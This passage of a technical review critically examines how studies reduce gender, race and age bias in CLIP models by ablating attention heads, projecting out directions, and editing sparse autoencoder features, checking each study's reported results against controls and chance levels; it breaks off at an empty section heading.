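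Sample size also partly explains why 19 occupations have gender gaps but only seven have age gaps. Annotators judged only about 5% of the people in FACET to be over 65, and couldn't judge the age of another 21%. With so few older people, a real age difference is less likely to be statistically significant.

An auditor could test whether the model spreads age information over many heads by ranking the heads without using text, according to how differently each responds to photographs of younger and older people in the same occupation. If ablating the top heads in this ranking also failed to narrow the age gaps, the text-based ranking would be a less likely explanation for the earlier failure.

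## Other experiments that remove attention heads

Yasser and colleagues chose heads by comparing each head's average output with words for demographic groups. Three other studies disable CLIP heads chosen by different criteria. *Pruning the Paradox*, published in November 2025, removes heads whose TextSpan texts all fit one concept. Yeo and colleagues' method, Locate-Then-Correct, looks for the heads most responsible for wrong answers. It appeared in a 2025 preprint that became a 2026 conference paper, *Locate then Correct*. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) chooses heads by their responses to labelled inputs.

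| Method | Basis for choosing heads | What replaces their output | Random heads tested for bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET audit | Similarity to words for groups and occupations | Average output | Yes |
| Concept consistency | Five TextSpan texts that fit one label | Zero | No |
| Locate-Then-Correct | Responsibility for wrong answers | Average output | Only together with a second treatment |
| Neural interventions | Response to labelled inputs | Demographic prototype or zero | Not mentioned in the abstract |

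### Heads whose texts fit one concept

The concept consistency score counts how many of a head's TextSpan texts match a single label. *Pruning the Paradox* calculates it for heads in the last four layers:

1. Run TextSpan and keep five texts for each head.
2. Ask ChatGPT for one label that describes them.
3. Ask other language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) whether each text fits the label.
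4. Count the texts that fit.

For head L23H4 in the large OpenCLIP model, TextSpan returns "Playful siblings", "A photo of a young person", "Image with three people", "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". All five fit the label "People", so the head scores 5. Head L21H2 also has the texts about a woman and a man, but it has "An image with dogs" too, and it did not score 5.

One of the researchers checked 100 of the texts by hand. Agreement with the language models exceeded 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, according to *Concept consistency score*, a summary by Thoughtworks, a company involved in the work. The consistency score therefore seems fairly reliable as a measure of how narrow a head's texts are. It doesn't depend on their subject, so a head for colours can score 5 as easily as a head for gender.

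The score helps predict which heads matter for classification accuracy. The researchers disabled heads by setting their attention weights to zero. Removing heads that scored 5 lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of low-scoring or random heads. The labels were also informative. Removing location heads from a ViT-B/16 model reduced its accuracy at recognising locations from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect.

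For bias, they searched FairFace for 104 occupations with neutral captions and measured MaxSkew in the top 900 results. The preprint gives these scores before and after they removed every head that scored 5:

| Model and training data | Heads removed | Race MaxSkew | Gender MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 | 61.75 → 60.47 | 41.24 → 41.11 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 11 | 49.20 → 48.32 | 21.35 → 20.97 |
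| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 | 64.61 → 55.55 | 40.19 → 38.21 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 13 | 59.21 → 56.72 | 43.55 → 43.11 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 | 59.28 → 59.75 | 34.70 → 32.23 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 21 | 61.92 → 55.59 | 43.02 → 39.17 |

The largest change is in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, where race MaxSkew fell from 64.61 to 55.55. If each of FairFace's seven race groups has an equal target, the most over-represented group's share of the results dropped from about 27% to 25%. Several other changes are tiny, such as the gender change in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which amounts to about one photograph in 900. Race MaxSkew rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, although *Pruning the Paradox* describes a consistent reduction across all models.

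The reductions were larger on SocialCounterfactuals, where the test used only the top four results of each search. Gender MaxSkew for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, for example, fell from 4.05 to 1.22. A search that returns two men and two women scores 0, and one with a three-to-one split scores 41. If ten searches in a hundred had a three-to-one split and the rest were even, the average would be about 4.05, and with three such searches it would be about 1.22. The 70% reduction could therefore come from changing one picture in each of seven searches.

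### Why a worse search can look less biased

*Pruning the Paradox* concludes that heads with high consistency scores are the main contributors to social bias. Its accuracy experiments compare removing these heads with removing random ones, but its bias experiments don't. That comparison is needed because damage to the model can lower MaxSkew by itself.

Suppose men make up 76% of the top 900 results for an occupation, which gives a gender MaxSkew of 42. Removing some heads unrelated to gender then worsens the search so much that a tenth of the results are effectively random faces from a gender-balanced collection. The share of men falls to 73% and MaxSkew to 38. This four-point drop in MaxSkew is larger than all but one of the gender changes in the table.

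Removing the same number of random heads would be a useful control but might not be enough, because it would lower accuracy less than removing the high-scoring heads does. A stricter test would compare removing the high-scoring heads with removing a larger set of other heads that lowers accuracy by the same amount. If removing the high-scoring heads still reduced MaxSkew more, damage to the model would be a less likely explanation.

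The labels also give little reason to suspect these heads. Across the six models, 79 heads scored 5, of which 20 are labelled "Locations", 13 "Objects" and 11 "Colors". Only one, L23H4, is labelled "People", and none has a label for gender, race or age. Some heads with more relevant labels scored lower, so the researchers left them in place. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, these include heads labelled "People", "Professions" and "Occupations".

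A location head could still affect results by race, as the "East Africa" neuron suggests, but the FairFace results show no clear sign of this. Race MaxSkew rose for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which lost nine location heads, and fell most for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which lost only one.

### Finding heads from the model's mistakes

Locate-Then-Correct starts from pictures that contradict a stereotype. In a picture of a female pilot, the cockpit is evidence for "pilot", but her gender may push the model towards "flight attendant". The model probably answers correctly when the heads that respond to occupation outweigh those that respond to gender, and wrongly when they don't.

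Yeo and colleagues used the generated pictures in GenderBias-VL. They paired each occupation with a related one that employs more people of the opposite gender, and set aside 25 occupations for choosing heads. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Take the ten of these occupations with the largest gender gaps, and separate the pictures that the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
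2. For each picture, calculate how much each head directly favours the model's answer over the alternative. Record only the head with the largest contribution.
3. Calculate how often each head comes first among the wrong answers and how often it does so among the right ones.
4. Subtract the second share from the first. A large positive result marks a head as a likely source of bias, and a large negative one marks it as useful for recognising the occupation.

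For example, suppose head A comes first for 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and head B comes first for 20% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. Two other heads each come first for 10% of both. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of heads that come first at least once, which here is 1/4. Head A's share of wrong answers minus its share of right ones is 0.4, so the method treats it as a gender head. Head B's difference is −0.4, so the method treats it as an occupation head. The other two heads have a difference of 0, so they are treated as neither.

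The calculation uses no words for gender. If most of the mistakes came from age or clothing, the method could pick heads related to those instead, so an auditor would still have to find out what the chosen heads respond to.

The "correct" part of the method treats the two kinds of heads differently. It mean-ablates the gender heads and strengthens the occupation heads with class information, a step that Yeo and colleagues call knowledge injection. GPT-4o first lists visual differences between the two occupations. Subtracting one feature's text embedding from the other's gives a direction u, which the researchers scale to length 1. They then change each occupation head's output c to

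c + (c·u)u

This doubles the part of the output that lies along u. For instance, an occupation head that already responds to a cockpit then contributes more strongly.

### Separating ablation from added information

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on the remaining 152 occupations, so they avoided choosing and testing heads on the same images, as the FACET audit did. The table shows each model's average accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, for the ten occupations where its gap was originally largest. The average over all 152 is in brackets.

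| Treatment | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 (16.3) | 54.7 (12.9) | 67.7 (15.2) |
| Heads chosen by hand from TextSpan labels | 42.2 (11.0) | 42.7 (10.2) | 57.8 (12.7) |
| Heads chosen by error, ablation only | 43.9 (10.9) | 43.7 (10.7) | 59.5 (12.4) |
| Heads chosen by error, class information only | 18.2 (10.7) | 24.8 (10.3) | 30.3 (10.6) |
| Heads chosen by error, both steps | 10.0 (9.4) | 18.0 (9.8) | 27.4 (10.1) |
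| Random heads, both steps | 30.5 (12.2) | 35.3 (14.6) | 33.4 (15.0) |

For ViT-B/16, the full method reduced the gap from 74.0 to 10.0, compared with 42.2 for the heads chosen by hand. But only the full method adds class information, so this is not a fair comparison of how to choose heads. With ablation alone, choosing heads by error left a gap of 43.9, slightly larger than with the hand-chosen heads. The same was true of the other two models.

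Class information had a much larger effect than ablation. Used alone, it reduced the gap in ViT-B/16 to 18.2. Ablating random heads and using class information worked better than only ablating the hand-chosen heads.

Adding class information can close a gap without removing its cause. Suppose that for pictures of female pilots, the occupation heads raise the score for "pilot" relative to "flight attendant" by 0.02, and the gender heads lower it by 0.03. The model then predicts "flight attendant" by a margin of 0.01. Doubling the occupation heads' contribution to 0.04 corrects the prediction but leaves the gender heads' contribution unchanged. Ablating the gender heads would also correct it, and only this ablation tests whether they caused the mistake.

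The choice of heads still matters, since applying both steps to heads chosen based on error left smaller gaps than applying them to random heads in all three models. Where the information is added also matters. When the researchers added the same kind of information to ViT-B/16's whole image embedding, the gap was still 56.7.

There is no result for ablating random heads without adding class information, which makes the fall from 74.0 to 43.9 hard to judge. The test set has only about 17 pictures per gender for each occupation, so some of the ten largest of the 152 gaps are probably large by chance. Almost any change to the model could make those gaps shrink.

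The average over all occupations avoids this problem, but it would be well above zero even for an unbiased model. With 17 independent pictures per gender and an accuracy of 80%, the gap would average about 11 points by chance. This chance gap should be somewhat lower for GenderBias-VL because its pictures come in matched pairs. Even so, an average gap of 9 to 11 points may reflect little bias that these tests could detect.

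The search results have a similar limit. In ViT-B/16, the full method reduced the average MaxSkew for the top ten pictures from 29.9 to 21.9, close to the chance level of about 21.

### Labels and errors often lead to the same heads

Yeo and colleagues also searched FairFace for ten descriptions of people, including "evil", "smart" and "criminal". They used heads already chosen for GenderBias-VL and did not add class information, because these searches have no correct class. This makes the comparison between the two ways of choosing heads much fairer. Here is the gender MaxSkew for the top 1,000 results:

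| Heads ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| Chosen by hand from TextSpan labels | 16.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| Chosen by error | 16.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |

In ViT-B/16, either choice reduced the over-represented gender's share of the results from about 68% to 59%. Both approaches probably selected the same heads, since their scores are identical in two models. Their results on GenderBias-VL differ slightly, possibly because the researchers used different averages for mean ablation.

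This is good evidence that text labels can identify heads involved in gender bias. The error-based method doesn't use words for gender, yet it gives much the same result as a person reading the labels. It also saves that person from reading lists for dozens of heads.

TextSpan's descriptions of the error-based heads are mostly about people. The top head is L23H4 in ViT-L/14, L31H7 in ViT-H/14 and L11H4 in ViT-B/16. The first two texts for L31H7 are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". L11H4 is less obviously connected with gender. Its first text is about a group of five people, and "A photo of a woman" comes fifth, so an auditor who read only the first few texts might miss the connection.

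Yeo and colleagues also had a language model write captions for the pictures and calculated how much each word contributed to a match with the chosen heads. The top words for the gender heads included "male", "female", "his" and "her", while those for the occupation heads included "office", "desk" and "laptop". Because the captions were designed to mention gender, the absence of gender words from the occupation heads' combined lists is more informative than their presence in the gender heads' lists. However, "female" is among the top words for one individual occupation head, L22H2 in ViT-L/14, so strengthening that head may also strengthen some gender information.

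Labels may be less useful for other biases. On Waterbirds, the error-based method picked head L10H10 in ViT-B/16. Ablating certain other heads reduced the model's accuracy at naming the background much more than ablating the heads chosen by error. The researchers concluded that L10H10 helps to associate backgrounds with kinds of birds. Its TextSpan texts, such as "Tranquil boating on a lake", describe scenery and don't indicate this role. For gender, the same heads both recognised the trait and contributed to the biased answers, which may explain why labels worked so well.

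Choosing heads by error did not always reduce background bias more than choosing them by hand. With ablation alone, the error-based method raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.5% to 51.8%, compared with 61.8% for heads chosen by hand. The error-based method had selected only one head to ablate here.

### Choosing heads from labelled inputs

*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* identifies "expert" heads by examining how the model responds to inputs with demographic labels. It then replaces these heads' outputs at the class token with demographic prototypes or zeros. The abstract reports that this significantly reduces gender and ethnicity bias in retrieval and zero-shot classification without a loss of performance, but gives no figures.

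Labelled images could help find heads for traits that words describe poorly, which may include age in the FACET audit. As with heads chosen by text labels, only ablation can show whether these heads affect the model's answers.

The choice of replacement for a head's output can also matter. Suppose a head outputs 3 for photographs of men and −3 for photographs of women. Zero ablation changes both values to 0, while replacing every output with a "female" prototype changes both to −3. Either way, the head no longer separates men from women.

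In an image search with one caption, the two replacements should give similar rankings, since each adds one fixed vector to every photograph's embedding. The rankings may not be identical, because cosine similarity also depends on the length of the whole embedding. In classification, the female prototype could push predictions for everyone towards "nurse" and away from "doctor", which might shrink the gender gap while increasing the number of wrong answers for men.

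Changing only the class token also leaves demographic information in the image patches. If the chosen head is in an earlier layer, later heads can still collect that information from the patches and add it to the final embedding. This is less of a concern for heads in the last layer.

### Where the results agree and clash

Three of the four methods select head L23H4 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. The FACET audit selects it based on words for gender, Locate-Then-Correct based on mistakes, and the consistency score based on how narrow the head's texts are. The consistency score provides the weakest support because it also selects 20 other heads.

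L23H4 might explain most of the gender result for that model in *Pruning the Paradox*, where removing all 21 heads lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace by 3.85 points. When Yeo and colleagues ablated only the heads they had linked to gender, of which L23H4 ranked highest, MaxSkew fell by 3.9 points. The two studies used different captions and ablation methods, so the similarity could be a coincidence. A simple test would be to remove the other 20 heads and keep L23H4.

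The studies differ on whether reducing bias lowers the model's accuracy. *Pruning the Paradox* presents a trade-off between the two, whereas accuracy rose slightly in the FACET audit and *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* reports no loss. The number and type of heads removed probably explain much of the difference. The FACET audit removed four heads for gender, while pruning by consistency score removed up to 21, including many that help the model recognise objects and places.

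It is also unclear whether larger models spread gender bias over more heads. In the GenderBias-VL test, ablating the heads chosen on the basis of error reduced the gap for the ten worst occupations by 41% in ViT-B/16, 20% in ViT-L/14 and 12% in ViT-H/14. Smaller reductions in larger models would make sense if those models relied less on a few heads. But in the FairFace results from *Pruning the Paradox*, the two ViT-L/14 models had the largest reductions in gender MaxSkew.

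Thoughtworks reports an attempt to explain why larger models lose less accuracy when high-scoring heads are removed. The researchers counted the concepts shared by more than one of these heads and divided by the total number of high-scoring heads. The ratio was lower in larger models, so they concluded that these models distribute information across heads instead of duplicating it. However, each shared concept counts once, no matter how many heads share it. The nine location heads in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 add no more to the count than two would, so the ratio could miss a lot of duplication.

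None of these studies provides evidence about race as specific as the evidence about L23H4 and gender. Yeo and colleagues tested only gender, and the FACET audit covered gender and age. *Pruning the Paradox* found lower race MaxSkew in five of six models, but it removed many heads at once, and none of the removed heads had a race label. Repeating the error-based search on pictures that show the same occupation and differ only in race could show whether a few heads matter for race too.

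## Experiments that alter directions and sparse features

Directions and sparse features are narrower targets than a whole attention head such as L23H4, which responds to more than gender. A researcher can remove one direction from an embedding, or reduce a few sparse features, and leave the rest unchanged.

### Projecting out a direction

The simplest way to remove a direction is orthogonal projection, the same step that TextSpan uses to remove each chosen text from a head's outputs. For an embedding z and a direction g,

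z′ = z − (z·g / |g|²) g

Suppose the first entry of an embedding represents gender and the second represents occupation, so g is (1, 0). The caption "doctor" has the embedding (0.3, 0.9), a photograph of a male doctor has (0.6, 0.8) and one of a female doctor has (−0.6, 0.8). The dot products with the caption are 0.90 for the man and 0.54 for the woman, so the man ranks higher. Projecting out g changes the caption's embedding to (0, 0.9), and both photographs then score 0.72.

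The photographs' embeddings stay the same in this example, as they did when Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, applied projection to CLIP. They changed only the text embeddings. To define what to remove, they embedded prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", made these vectors the columns of a matrix A, and multiplied each caption's embedding by

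P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This removes everything that a combination of the prompts can express, which is more than gender. In the earlier example with "man" at (0.8, 0.6) and "woman" at (0.8, −0.6), the first entry stood for "person" and the second for gender. Combinations of those two vectors can produce any vector with two entries, so P₀ would delete "person" along with gender. Projecting out only the difference, (0, 1.2), would keep "person".

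Plain projection gave mixed results from the start. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 48.1% but lowered it for hair colour on CelebA from 75.9% to 61.4%. (The paper gives figures identical to these CelebA results for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, so one set may be a copying error.)

Chuang and colleagues therefore added a calibration step. They took pairs of captions such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", which should have the same embedding once gender is removed, and penalised any remaining difference. For a single pair with difference d, calibration divides the part of a vector along d by 1 + λ|d|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With d = (0, 1.2) and their setting of λ = 1,000, it divides the gender part by 1,441.

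Worst-group accuracy for hair colour rose to 82.2% with calibration. For FairFace searches, Chuang and colleagues reported only the calibrated version. It halved gender MaxSkew in ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102, but hardly changed it in ViT-L/14, from 0.206 to 0.200.

### Projection can make the bias worse

In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) retested projection on two other CLIP models, ViT-B/16 and a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. They used stereotype queries such as "a photo of a criminal" and measured gender MaxSkew in the top 500 results. UTKFace is another collection of labelled face photographs.

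| Collection | ViT-B/16, before → after projection | ViT-L/14, before → after projection |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0.346 → 0.521 | 0.326 → 0.164 |
| UTKFace | 0.321 → 0.387 | 0.185 → 0.220 |
| CelebA | 0.555 → 0.382 | 0.536 → 0.355 |

Assuming the targets are equal, the over-represented gender's share of the FairFace results rose from about 71% to 84% in ViT-B/16 and fell from about 69% to 59% in ViT-L/14. Calibration raised gender MaxSkew in ViT-B/16 further, to 0.596.

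The outcome also depends on the query. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) report gender MaxSkew, multiplied by 100, for projection in ViT-B/16 on FairFace. Projection lowered skew from 22.9 to 15.4 for queries with adjectives, but raised it from 33.7 to 37.4 for occupations and from 33.8 to 52.0 for stereotypes.

Removing a gender direction can increase bias if gender also affects the embedding along other directions. Suppose photographs of men are at (0.5, 0.5) and photographs of women at (−0.5, −0.5), and the direction computed from gender words captures only the first entry. If the caption "criminal" is at (−0.2, 0.3), photographs of men score 0.05 and photographs of women −0.05, a gap of 0.10. Projecting out the first entry changes the caption to (0, 0.3), and the gap grows to 0.30 because the first entry was partly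 cancelling a larger bias in the second.

Another possibility is that projection damages the caption. Guimard and colleagues tested this with 100 professions in ViT-B/16. After projection, captions such as "a photo of a female doctor" had an average cosine similarity of only 0.415 with the original "a photo of a doctor". The similarity between the male and female captions for a profession also fell, from 0.956 to 0.916. If P₀ removes a large part of what the two captions share, their small remaining differences become larger relative to what is left. A caption that has lost most of its meaning may then rank faces by unrelated details that happen to differ between men and women.

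Either way, a direction's name is not enough to identify it as the source of a bias. Repeating the test with only the difference between male and female prompts would help distinguish the two explanations, because this should keep more of the caption's meaning.

### Gender lies along several directions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* that one direction does not contain all of a model's gender information. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender from a ViT-B/32 model's embeddings of FairFace images, removed the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process. They found these directions using labelled faces instead of text.

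| Directions removed | Accuracy at predicting gender |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 5 | 67.7% |
| 10 | 59.3% |

The first direction is the best one the classifier could find with labelled data, but removing it caused a drop of less than two percentage points. Removing a direction computed from a few words is unlikely to cause a larger drop.

Removing many directions for one trait can also remove much of the information about others. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for age, accuracy at predicting gender fell to 55.5%, lower than after removing ten directions for gender. Accuracy at predicting race fell from 71.4% to 30.8%.

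A model's outputs can become less biased even if gender remains easy to predict from its embeddings. Zhao and colleagues also tested an older method that finds the 100 embedding coordinates most useful for predicting an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. A classifier could still predict gender with 94.0% accuracy afterwards. But in searches of Flickr30K with gender-neutral captions, the method lowered the average skew from 0.172 to 0.074, and removing five learned directions lowered it to 0.070. An auditor therefore has to test the model's outputs as well as what a classifier can recover from its embeddings.

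### Turning sparse features up and down

Guimard and colleagues' own method, Sparse Embedding Modulation (SEM), changes many sparse features by different amounts instead of deleting a direction. Like projection, it edits only the caption. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the text embeddings of 8.5 million captions. The version that uses demographic prompts works as follows:

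1. Run the caption, such as "a photo of a criminal", through the autoencoder to get the strength of each feature.
2. Give each feature a content score, which is the share of 328 neutral captions for which the feature is weaker than it is for this caption. The neutral captions cover varied subjects, such as "A golden retriever fetching a stick in a park."
3. Give each feature a bias score, using 20 captions for each demographic group, such as "A portrait of a man." A feature scores high if it is stronger for one group than for the neutral captions and for the other groups. The comparison between groups protects features that respond to any person.
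4. Combine the two scores into a multiplier M, which is below 1 if the bias score is higher and above 1 if the content score is higher.
5. Change the feature's strength h to Mh + (1 − M)m, where m is its median strength over the neutral captions, and convert the result back into an embedding.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 for the caption and a median strength of 0.5 over the neutral captions. Setting M to 0.2 lowers its strength to 0.8, close to the neutral median, while setting M to 1.5 raises it to 2.75.

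SEM doesn't require names for the features it uses. It compares each feature's responses to different captions, so it also avoids the problem of matching image vectors with text vectors. But it can't locate the part of the image encoder that responds to gender, because it doesn't change the photographs' embeddings.

SEM kept more of the captions' meaning than projection did. In the test with 100 professions, the similarity between the gendered captions and the original neutral one was 0.878 with SEM and 0.415 with projection. The similarity between the male and female versions also rose from 0.956 to 0.974.

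### Gender and race in profession scores

The method depends on the features separating profession from gender and race better than the original embedding does. Guimard and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to predict a person's profession, using data with equal numbers of people from each demographic group in every profession. They then trained a second classifier to predict gender or race from the profession scores alone. If those scores contained no information about gender, the second classifier would predict it with about 50% accuracy.

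| ViT-B/16, predicting from profession scores | Using CLIP embeddings | Using sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.3% | 80.0% |
| Race | 95.7% | 75.5% |

They convert such figures into a disentanglement score:

D = 1 − (accuracy from profession scores − chance) / (accuracy from all features − chance)

D is 1 if the profession scores are no help in predicting the group and 0 if they predict it as well as the features do. Since a classifier that uses all the features is almost perfect, D for gender rises from about 0.15 to 0.40. For race, where guessing among seven groups would be right 14% of the time, it rises from about 0.05 to 0.29.

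The sparse features are an improvement, but the profession scores still reveal most of the information about both traits. Part of the improvement may come from the larger number of inputs. The profession classifier has 16,384 features instead of the 512 entries of a ViT-B/16 embedding, which gives it more ways to predict profession without using features related to gender. An untrained autoencoder of the same size would be a useful control.

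### How much of the improvement comes from changing features

Guimard and colleagues tested several versions of SEM on FairFace. One uses demographic prompts, as described above. Another uses no words for gender or race. In that version, a language model writes ten paraphrases of the query, and SEM takes each feature's median strength across them and turns down features that seem unrelated to the query's content. The table gives MaxSkew for stereotype queries and includes two partial versions of the paraphrase method.

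| Treatment | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.326 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| Projection | 0.521 | 0.164 | 0.818 | 0.783 |
| SEM with demographic prompts | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.749 | 0.706 |
| SEM with paraphrases | 0.268 | 0.328 | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| Paraphrases and autoencoder, no features turned up or down | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.659 | 0.573 |
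| Paraphrases only, no autoencoder | 0.325 | 0.262 | 0.669 | 0.626 |

With demographic prompts, SEM lowered all four scores. In ViT-B/16, the over-represented gender's share fell from about 71% to 66%, assuming equal targets. In ViT-L/14, the largest racial group's share fell from about 32% to 29%. These improvements are modest but more consistent than those from projection.

The paraphrase version's apparent advantage on race doesn't come from turning down features, as the last two rows show. Paraphrasing the query without any autoencoder lowered race MaxSkew in ViT-B/16 to 0.669, a larger reduction than the full method achieved. Passing the paraphrases through the autoencoder without changing any feature's median strength gave even lower scores. In all four columns, turning down the features made the FairFace results worse.

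An autoencoder never reproduces an embedding exactly, so converting a caption's embedding into sparse features and back changes it even if nobody edits the features, and this change can alter the search results. Any experiment that edits sparse features and then uses the reconstructed embedding therefore mixes the effects of the edit and the reconstruction.

Turning features down helped in some other tests. For stereotype queries on CelebA, it lowered gender MaxSkew in ViT-L/14 from 0.490 to 0.413. It also raised that model's worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 64.0% to 74.5%, still below the original CLIP model's 78.0%.

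For the version with demographic prompts, Guimard and colleagues don't report results for captions that the autoencoder reconstructs without editing, so some of the FairFace improvement could also come from reconstruction. The classification results are more encouraging, because general damage to the captions would be unlikely to improve worst-group accuracy for hair colour in both models. It rose from 61.2% to 70.9% in ViT-B/16 and from 78.0% to 82.4% in ViT-L/14.

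### Finding features with labelled faces

An and colleagues' method, DeBiasLens, uses labelled photographs to find features for each group. They presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. For the image encoder, they trained a sparse autoencoder on FairFace embeddings without using the demographic labels, then used the labels to choose features:

1. For each group, find the features that are active for at least 90% of its faces.
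2. Discard any feature that also reaches 90% for another group of the same kind.
3. Of those left, choose the one with the highest average strength in the group.

For gender, this gives one feature for men and one for women. DeBiasLens sets the chosen features to zero and reconstructs the embedding. It then mixes the reconstruction v̂ with the original embedding v:

v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

At α = 1, the model uses only the reconstruction. An and colleagues chose α = 0.6 for most experiments.

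The cut-off in these rules can admit features that barely distinguish the two groups. For example, a feature that is active for 91% of women and 89% of men would qualify as a feature for women. To check the chosen features, An and colleagues looked at the faces that activated each one most strongly and found that these faces mostly shared the expected trait.

This check doesn't require a list of candidate words or a close match between image and text vectors. But the images that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical of those it responds to, as Goh and colleagues found with their "East Africa" neuron. Features can also combine traits. An and colleagues found that 40% of the 25 age features they examined leaned towards one gender. When they trained an autoencoder on CelebA instead, a feature for women also responded to hairstyle.

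### Gender features do no better than random ones

To test whether the features affect the expected kind of bias, An and colleagues switched off the gender, age or race features in ViT-B/16's image encoder and compared the results with switching off random features. These are the MaxSkew scores, multiplied by 100, at α = 1:

| Features switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
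| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

An and colleagues conclude that switching off each type of feature selectively reduces the matching kind of bias. The table supports this for age and race but not for gender. Switching off the gender features lowered gender skew by only 0.1 more than switching off random features, a difference of less than one photograph in the top 1,000. Switching off the age features lowered gender skew more than switching off the gender features did.

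The results for age and race are much stronger. Race features lowered race skew by 14.1 points compared with random features, but age skew by only 2.3. Age features lowered age skew by 17.4 points and raised race skew by 5.4. General damage to the embeddings would be unlikely to produce such different effects.

The random control may still be too weak. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive for any given image, so switching off a random one often changes nothing. DeBiasLens chooses features that are active for at least 90% of a group. A fairer comparison would switch off the same number of other features that are active just as often.

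The untreated model's high age score, about 101, may reflect the make-up of the test photographs more than any bias in CLIP. People in their twenties make up 31% of the photographs. If the target is an equal share for each of FairFace's nine age groups, a random selection would score about ln(0.31 × 9) ≈ 1.03, or 103 on this scale. The age features still clearly affect which ages appear in the results.

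### How much comes from the reconstruction

The scores for random features also give an estimate of how much the reconstruction contributes. An and colleagues report the overall change in skew at α = 0.6 separately from the scores after treatment. They give the changes as percentages, but the numbers fit together only as points on the skew scale. Adding them to the scores after treatment gives the untreated scores in this table:

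| Kind of skew | Untreated | Random features off | Matching features off | Share of the drop that also occurs with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21.9 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 98% |
| Age | 101.2 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 30% |
| Race | 62.2 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 19% |

Random features reproduce 7.8 points of the 8.0-point drop in the gender score, so those 7.8 points most likely come from the reconstruction itself. At α = 1, random features reproduce 11.3 of 11.4 points. A separate experiment in the paper gives an untreated gender score of 18.8 instead of 21.9. With that baseline, the 8.0-point drop becomes 4.9 points, and random features still reproduce 4.7 of them.

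Replacing embeddings with reconstructions also damages the model. On Imagenette, an easy set of ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell as An and colleagues increased α in the image encoder:

| α | Imagenette accuracy | Gender skew on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 18.8 |
| 0.4 | 99.0% | 16.2 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 14.2 |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 11.7 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 10.6 |

As with removing attention heads, a search can return a more even mix of men and women because it has become less accurate, even if it is still gender-biased. The fall to 59.1% on Imagenette probably overstates the damage to searches for faces, because the autoencoder was trained on faces and Imagenette contains objects such as fish and parachutes. But switching off random features gives the same final gender skew as switching off gender features, so most of the reduction from 14.2 to 10.6 is hard to attribute to the choice of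 gender features.

The embeddings also keep most of their gender information, and it is still easy to recover. A classifier predicted gender with 95.9% accuracy from the original embeddings and 92.7% from the full reconstructions. An and colleagues argue that the remaining information is spread over different sets of features for different images, so no single direction should consistently separate the groups.

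DeBiasLens had a larger effect in ViT-B/16's text encoder, where α = 0.6 lowered gender skew for queries with adjectives from 21.9 to 7.1. An and colleagues report that switching off gender features there hardly affected age or race. At α = 1, however, gender skew rose back to 13.2. The stronger edit may have made the results favour the other gender, which would also raise MaxSkew because it doesn't record which group is over-represented. Without scores for random features in the text encoder, it is again unclear how much the reconstruction contributed.

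There is a simple way to avoid this problem. Instead of replacing the embedding with a reconstruction, an auditor can subtract only the chosen features' contributions from the original:

v′ = v − Σ zⱼwⱼ

Here zⱼ is the strength of a chosen feature and wⱼ is its decoder vector. If the auditor removes no features, the embedding stays exactly the same, so any change in the results must come from the features removed. Removing DeBiasLens's gender features this way would test whether they contribute to the bias.

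## From a component's label to a claim of harm

If an auditor subtracts a gender feature from CLIP's embeddings and the search results change, the feature affects the results. It doesn't follow that the feature harms anyone. The claim that "a gender head in CLIP harms female doctors", for example, depends on five steps:

1. The label describes the component: "woman" is a good account of what the head responds to.
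2. The component carries the attribute: its output differs between photographs of women and men.
3. The model uses that information for the task: it changes the scores for "doctor".
4. This use produces different outcomes: the model recognises fewer female doctors than male ones.
5. The difference harms someone in a particular use of the model.

A later step can fail even if the earlier ones hold, and step 2 can hold without step 1. For example, a head labelled "a silver colour" might separate men from women if more of the men than the women in the photographs wear grey suits.

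### Testing whether a label fits

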